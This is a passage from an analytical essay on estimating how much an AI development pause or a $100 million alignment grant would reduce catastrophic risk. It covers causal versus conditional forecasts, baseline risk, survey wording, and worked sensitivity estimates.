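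To find the effect, the analyst has to keep the share of accidents the same in both cases:

*risk if somebody imposes a pause = P(accident) × risk with a pause after an accident + P(no accident) × risk with a pause and no accident*

This gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. The same calculation without a pause gives 22%, so the pause lowers the risk by seven percentage points. Statisticians write the forecast as P(catastrophe | pause) and the risk under an imposed pause as P(catastrophe | do(pause)). A government that already knows whether an accident has happened should use the matching row instead. If no accident has happened, pausing lowers the risk by five points.

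The error can also make a pause look more effective than it is. Governments willing to pause may be the same ones that inspect labs and pay for safety research, so some of the lower risk forecast under a pause would come from the inspections and the research. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that difference could come from the zone itself, which might have led to clashes between aircraft. But declaring one might also have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other dangerous steps.

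Even if the worlds with and without a policy are otherwise the same, people may adopt the policy only when they learn that it works well. *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives an example that also applies to a pause. Suppose a pause is equally likely to lower the risk by three points or by five, and a government commissions a study and pauses only if the answer is five. Forecasts conditional on a pause will then show a five-point effect, while pausing without the study would lower the risk by four points on average.

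Dynomight's most reliable remedy is to make the decision at random, at least sometimes. For example, a decision-maker could roll a twenty-sided die, decide by coin flip if it lands on 20, and otherwise cancel all the bets and decide freely. No government will decide on an AI pause by coin flip, but a survey can ask people to imagine that one did. It also helps to ask about a pause that starts next month and a catastrophe that comes later, because this rules out cases where the catastrophe causes the pause, though not cases where an earlier accident causes both.

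The analyst can also ask separately about worlds with and without an accident, as in the table. This works only for things that come before the pause. Asking for the risk "given a pause in which researchers solve alignment" would assume the progress that the pause is supposed to produce.

### The baseline as a cap

No action can lower the risk by more than the baseline, and people's estimates of the baseline differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, Metaculus forecasters attributed about three percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for the same outcomes from any cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)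 found a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject.

If all four groups thought a pause would remove 30% of the risk, they would report reductions of about 0.9, 1.5, 7.5 and 15 percentage points. The largest reduction would be almost 17 times the smallest, even though the groups agreed on the pause's proportional effect. An analyst should therefore divide each person's reduction by that person's baseline risk before concluding that people disagree about the policy.

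Saeri and colleagues had this problem with their results. The risks that started highest fell the most, and they couldn't tell whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether there was just more risk to remove. The risks from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and cyberattacks, and from misalignment all fell by between 40% and 50% of their starting levels, which suggests that starting levels explain much of the pattern.

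The cap also depends on whether the baseline risk assumes that somebody builds human-level AI. In the forum exchange, a third participant pointed out that the sceptic should use a baseline that does. Ord's total of 10%, for example, is a 20% risk once such AI arrives. A pause that begins only then could lower the risk by more than ten points in the worlds where the pause happens.

### Insensitivity to length

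People asked about "a pause" may answer from a general feeling about pauses and give nearly the same estimate for six months as for five years. Asking each person about several lengths shows whether they have done this, because their answers together imply a rate of safety progress.

The forum estimate passes the test. Suppose its author started from a 40% risk and expected one year to remove 10 percentage points and ten years to remove 20. The first year would then remove 25% of the risk, and each of the next nine would remove about 4.4% of the remaining risk. This resembles the early burst of progress in Bostrom's late pause. If someone instead expects the risk to be 30% after either one year or ten, they must think progress stops after the first year, and the analyst should ask why.

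Risk estimates from formal models can be very sensitive to the length of a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mutual pause that both sides obey leaves a 6.7% risk of catastrophe if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36. Those figures assume that takeoff, the rapid climb to superintelligence, would take 18 months at full speed. If it would take 36 months, the risks are 26.1% and 10.3%. These are model outputs, not forecasts, but they show that a survey has to specify the length of the pause and ask what respondents assume about the speed of AI progress.

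### Wording and respondents

Answers about tiny or unfamiliar probabilities depend heavily on the numbers people see. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents a forecasting tournament in which members of the public gave extinction a median chance of 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. One reader wondered whether experts would show the same effect. An analyst could find out by asking half the experts for percentages and half for odds. If the two groups' answers differ even tenfold, the format changes the estimate more than most of the policies under study do.

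Response options can also anchor people. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* criticizes the panel for offering only three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Someone who expects progress slower than the "slow" scenario has no good option.

Saeri and colleagues kept their description of mitigations short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the experts. They acknowledge that, as a result, experts may have imagined different policies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that respondents to another survey were unsure what a moratorium on digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own) would ban, who would enforce it and whether it would include China. It is probably better to describe the policy in detail and avoid suggesting any figure for the risk.

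Small details in a question's wording can also decide whether an event counts. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models had already been released.

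The choice of respondents also matters. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains part of the gap between them and AI researchers. Their question also had the word "unimpeded" added. If they took this to mean that nobody restrains AI, they estimated the risk without any safety policy, which is higher than the risk without one particular pause.

Experts in a field are not necessarily its best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of a randomised trial that tested how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. Both groups can be badly wrong about how quickly AI will improve. In the 2025 epidemic study, most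 participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Nobody can score forecasts of a pause's effect in the same way. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that once a decision-maker chooses one option, forecasts for the other can't be checked, so honest answers are hard to reward. The paper proposes asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for the outcome. For AI safety, respondents could predict how many deliberately hidden flaws auditors will find in a test model next year, then say how different results would change their estimate of the risk. Similarly, the laboratory forecasters thought a large human-caused epidemic would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

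### A set of questions

The questions below concern a twelve-month pause by US labs. An analyst can substitute another action, or another catastrophe to match the one valued in the cost-benefit analysis.

1. Suppose there is no such pause, and companies and governments do whatever safety work you otherwise expect. What is the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people by 2100?
2. Suppose a lottery held tomorrow, unconnected to anything happening in AI, forces all US labs to stop capabilities research for twelve months. Safety research and services for existing customers continue, and other countries are free to react. What is the chance now?
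3. What would it be if the pause lasted three months, three years or ten years?
4. How much later would AI capable of such a catastrophe first arrive anywhere in the world because of the twelve-month pause?
5. What is the chance that the twelve-month pause would raise the risk, and by how much would it do so in that case?
6. How would your first two answers change if an AI accident had killed a thousand people last month?

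The fourth question separates people who doubt that a pause delays dangerous AI from people who doubt that the extra time helps. The same respondents should answer all six questions, because the analyst needs each person's reduction, not the gap between two group medians. Suppose three people give risks of 5%, 10% and 50% without the pause, and 4%, 9% and 20% with it. The median falls by one percentage point. But their reductions are 1, 1 and 30 points, so a decision-maker who trusts all three equally should expect a reduction of almost 11 points.

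## Putting the factors together in two worked estimates

Multiplying the best guesses for each factor together can give a misleading estimate. The two examples here are a $100 million grant for alignment research and a 12-month pause agreed by the leading US labs. Both assume a baseline risk of 20%. Every other input is measured (observed), modelled (calculated from other inputs) or judged (guessed).

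### $100 million for alignment research

The formula for a problem with a deadline comes from "Logarithmic returns: estimating progress when difficulty is unknown". The estimate also needs the chance that a solution exists, as the Global Priorities Project essay recommends, and the share of the grant that other funders would not have supplied:

*risk reduction = extra share × chance a solution exists × points a solution removes × grant / (S × ln(y/z))*

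S is total spending by the deadline, y is the highest plausible cost of a solution, and z is the $3 billion spent so far.

| Input | Basis | Low effect | Central | High effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending by the deadline | Judged | $120 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Highest plausible cost of a solution | Judged | $18 trillion | $1 trillion | $144 billion |
| Chance that a solution exists | Modelled from a judged prior | 44% | 67% | 100% |
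| Points of risk a solution removes | Judged | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Share that others would not have supplied | Judged | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Risk reduction, percentage points | Modelled | 0.00005 | 0.0019 | 0.069 |

In the central case, as in the running example, the extra $100 million has a 0.057% chance of making the difference if a solution exists. Multiplying that chance by 67%, ten points and 50% gives 0.0019 points, or 0.019 points per $1 billion. None of the inputs in the table is measured, and even the $3 billion is rough because the published counts of safety spending are out of date.

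The grant is clearly better than not spending the money. It costs each American 30 cents, and at Jones's prices even the low figure is worth $3 to $5 to each of them, depending on whether the catastrophe would kill five ninths of the population or everyone. It is harder to tell whether another project would do more. The median funders' bar in Grilo's collection is a risk reduction of 0.022 points per $1 billion, or 0.0022 points for a $100 million grant, and the central estimate falls just short of that.

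### Why the mean exceeds the median

The high result is about 1,300 times the low one, but both are very unlikely. Suppose each of the five inputs independently has a 25% chance of its low value, a 50% chance of its central value and a 25% chance of its high value. The chance that all five are low is then one in 1,024, and the chance that all five are high is the same.

Across all 243 combinations, the median risk reduction is still 0.0019 points, but the mean is 0.0041. The mean is higher because favorable values raise the estimate by more than unfavorable values lower it. For example, the grant's effect rises by 300% if total spending is a quarter of the central guess, but falls by only 75% if spending is four times that guess.

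The grant therefore has only a 45% chance of beating the bar, but on average it removes nearly twice as much risk as the bar requires. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction should make the grant.

The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly as the ranges widen. Many simulations produce roughly lognormal results, which form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the middle 90% of those results spans a factor of 100, the mean is 2.7 times the median. For a factor of 1,000 it is 9 times the median, and for a factor of 10,000, 50 times. A mean like that comes mostly from a few extreme cases, so it's worth checking whether those cases are believable. In the grant estimate, 64% of the mean comes from the quarter of cases in which the field spends only $7.5 billion by the deadline.

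Total spending also accounts for most of the spread, contributing 60% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, where the variances of independent factors add up. The points a solution removes and the extra share contribute 15% each, and the other two inputs 5% each. Better forecasts of when the deadline falls and how much others will spend before it would improve this estimate more than further thought about whether alignment is solvable.

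An input's break-even value is the one at which the mean risk reduction exactly meets the bar while the other inputs keep their distributions. For the grant, the break-even values are:

- $36 billion for total spending by the deadline
- 6 points for the risk a solution removes
- 30% for the extra share
- 37% for the chance that a solution exists
- about $100 trillion for the highest plausible cost

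The break-even for total spending is close to the central guess of $30 billion, so a modest error in that guess could reverse the decision. The grant would still break even if the highest plausible cost were almost a hundred times its central guess.

These calculations all assume logarithmic returns. Using one of the other curves compared earlier would multiply the central estimate at $30 billion by a factor of 0.7 to about 4.

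### A 12-month pause by the leading US labs

The central estimate for the pause takes two lines. With six months of effective delay and 10% safety progress a year, the gain is:

*20 points × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.0 point*

A 15% chance that the pause instead adds three points of risk lowers the expected gain to:

*0.85 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 points*

The delay depends mainly on how far behind the nearest developer outside the agreement is (see "How much real delay a pause produces"). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023. That lag is the only measured input in either estimate. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at 4 to 8 months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because it would have less to copy. A range of 3 to 12 months covers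 these views, and the low end also allows for theft or for a strong US lab that stays outside the agreement.

The formula for the gain comes from "Modelling how risk falls during a delay", and the evidence on safety research is consistent with rates between about 1% and 30% a year. The chance of harm is a judgment, for reasons given in "How rivals' reactions can shrink or reverse the gain". If the pause made a less careful developer 30 percentage points more likely to launch first, and that developer's system carried ten points more risk, the pause would add three points of risk.

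The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. Break-even means the pause has no effect on risk.

| Input | Basis | Unfavourable, central, favourable | Net reduction, points | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress per year | Judged | 1%, 10%, 30% | −0.4 to 2.3 | 5% |
| Effective delay | Modelled from a measured lag | 3, 6, 12 months | 0.0 to 1.3 | 3 months |
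| Chance that the pause backfires | Judged | 45%, 15%, 5% | −0.8 to 0.8 | 25% |
| Risk added if it does | Judged | 9, 3, 1 points | −0.5 to 0.7 | 5.8 points |

Safety progress affects the estimate most, followed by the chance that the pause backfires. The pause adds 4 percentage points of risk if every input takes its unfavourable value, and removes about 5.7 if every input takes its favourable value.

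With the same 25%, 50% and 25% weights as before, the pause removes an average of 1.5 points when it works and adds an average of 4 points when it backfires, which happens 20% of the time. The mean reduction is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 4, or 0.4 points, about the same as the central estimate. But the pause has an even chance of removing at least one point, so here the median is higher than the mean. An analyst who reported medians instead of means would underrate the grant and overrate the pause.

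The break-even values above also leave out the people who would die while waiting for advanced AI. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a delay has to lower the risk by 0.7 points per year to save as many living people as would die because of it. For a six-month delay, that is about 0.35 points, slightly less than the central estimate of 0.4. Counting these deaths raises the break-even rate of safety progress from 5% to 9% a year and lowers the break-even chance of backfiring from 25% to 17%. The pause would fail Bostrom's stricter standard, which counts years of life and would require it to lower the risk by about one point.

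The harm might be smaller if the US could end the pause early. Lifland would have the US stop AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume if China seemed determined to race anyway. Parrack puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at nine to one, which should make a lost lead easier to recover. If an early restart limited the harm to one point, the expected gain would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

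The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the labs' agreement after the twelve months. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), removing the contest between labs closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated labs. A pause that left the labs less inclined to race could therefore be worth much more than the six months it gains, though the model doesn't show that a temporary pause would have this effect.

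The risk remains above 14% even with every input favourable. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year of delay they expect from their compute cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

### What a formal model adds

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models safety progress at a rate where each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That compounds to 64% a year, more than twice the top of the judged range above. But Gan chose the rate so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a pair of figures that Lifland and colleagues offered as an example, so the model can't independently confirm their judgment.

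It is more useful for showing what happens if the judgment is wrong. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with time, from the danger of taking the next step in capability, which doesn't depend on how fast a lab takes it. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk even when there are no rivals, because labs spend longer running models that are already dangerous. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7% of a lab's compute then adds 5.4 percentage points of risk.

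Unlike a steady slowdown, a pause is followed by faster progress as the lab catches up, so the lab spends less time at the dangerous levels. Even if safety research is useless, a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 points if it starts when AI has just automated software engineering, but raises it if it starts more than about 13 months later. The reduction from an early pause depends on faster catch-up not being more dangerous in itself, which people who worry about an overhang doubt.

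Gan also modeled safety research in ten different ways. Depending on the version, a cap on monthly risk raised the probability of catastrophe by as much as 24 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 74. A single figure for a policy's effect usually depends on a fixed assumption that could change the result this much.

### When the inputs move together

The calculations so far treat the inputs as independent, but they aren't, because they depend on how hard alignment is. Additional money or time matters only if alignment is too hard for developers to solve without the extra work, but not so hard that the extra work won't help.

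The table applies this to the pause. Its figures are illustrative, and they again give a baseline risk of 20%.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Risk at launch | Safety progress per year | Contribution to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 0% | 1 point |
| Middling | 35% | 20% | 30% | 7 points |
| Hopeless | 15% | 80% | 0% | 12 points |

Average safety progress is 10.5% a year, almost the same as in the central estimate. Six months of delay removes 1.1 points, compared with 1.0 in the simple calculation, and the whole reduction comes from the middling worlds. Ignoring the correlation therefore causes little error for a short pause in this example.

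Differences between worlds matter a lot for a long pause. With 10% progress a year in every world, ten years of delay would remove 13 points. In the table it removes only 6.8, because the middling worlds contribute just seven points to the baseline and waiting doesn't help in the others. An analyst who expects most of the danger to come from hopeless worlds should expect a long delay to help much less than the baseline suggests, unless people use the time to decide not to launch at all.

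Evidence about the difficulty of alignment is therefore valuable. Six months of delay reduces the risk by 3.3 points if alignment is of middling difficulty. A government that could tell the three cases apart would pause only in that one, so it would get the whole expected gain but bear the burdens of a pause only 35% of the time.

Correlation between the inputs can raise or lower the grant estimate. A near deadline could mean both less total spending and more risk for a solution to remove, and each of these raises the estimate. If low spending always comes with high removable risk, the mean rises from 0.0041 to 0.0059 points. But governments and labs might spend more on alignment when the danger is greater. If high spending always comes with high removable risk, the mean falls to 0.0026, still just above the 0.0022 bar.

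The chance that the pause does harm depends on its length. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing while two countries observe a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which they stopped. An analyst who judges that a one-year pause has a 15% chance of doing harm shouldn't use the same figure for a five-year pause.

### Checking somebody else's estimate

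Most bad estimates go wrong in a few familiar ways, and a reader can often find the mistake without rebuilding the whole calculation.

1. Is there a figure for the risk reduction at all? Under *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper, a commenter thought the summary was missing how much risk each dollar removes and asked what Jones had assumed. Without that figure, an argument for spending shows only that catastrophe would be very bad.

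2. Is the effect marginal or average? In the central grant estimate, spending between $3 billion and $30 billion removes 2.6 points, or about 0.0098 points per $100 million. The next $100 million removes 0.0038 before any allowance for replacement. Using the average would overstate the grant's effect 2.6 times.

3. Could the reduction exceed the baseline? In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's shift of chips from customers to safety research removes 24 points from a 75% risk, which is more than the whole of a 20% baseline. With a 25% baseline, the same model gives a fall to 14%, or 11 points. In both cases, total hazard over the period, which is −ln(1 − risk), falls by about half. Halving the hazard would take a 20% risk to about 11%, so that proportion is a better thing to borrow than the 24 points.

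4. What would others have done? *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that if one company pauses while the rest continue, it could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. An estimate for a pause should name the next developer in line and say how far behind it is. An estimate for a grant should say who else might have paid, and what they will now do with their money.

5. Can the effect be negative? Many estimates give a range that starts at zero, which rules out harm by assumption. The pause above loses more than half its expected gain once harm is possible. The grant estimate has the same fault, because it leaves out the chance that the research speeds up AI. At 10% safety progress a year, bringing dangerous AI forward by about 17 hours would cancel the grant's mean benefit.

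6. Does the same gain appear under both time and money? If the field spends $10 billion a year when the deadline arrives, six months of delay raises total spending from $30 billion to $35 billion. The grant formula values that extra $5 billion at about 0.18 points, while the pause formula values the same six months at 1.0. Some of the difference may come from work that money can't hurry, but both figures include the research done in those months, so the analyst shouldn't add them together. The delay also makes the grant less valuable. With $35 billion of spending instead of $30 billion, the grant removes about a seventh less risk.
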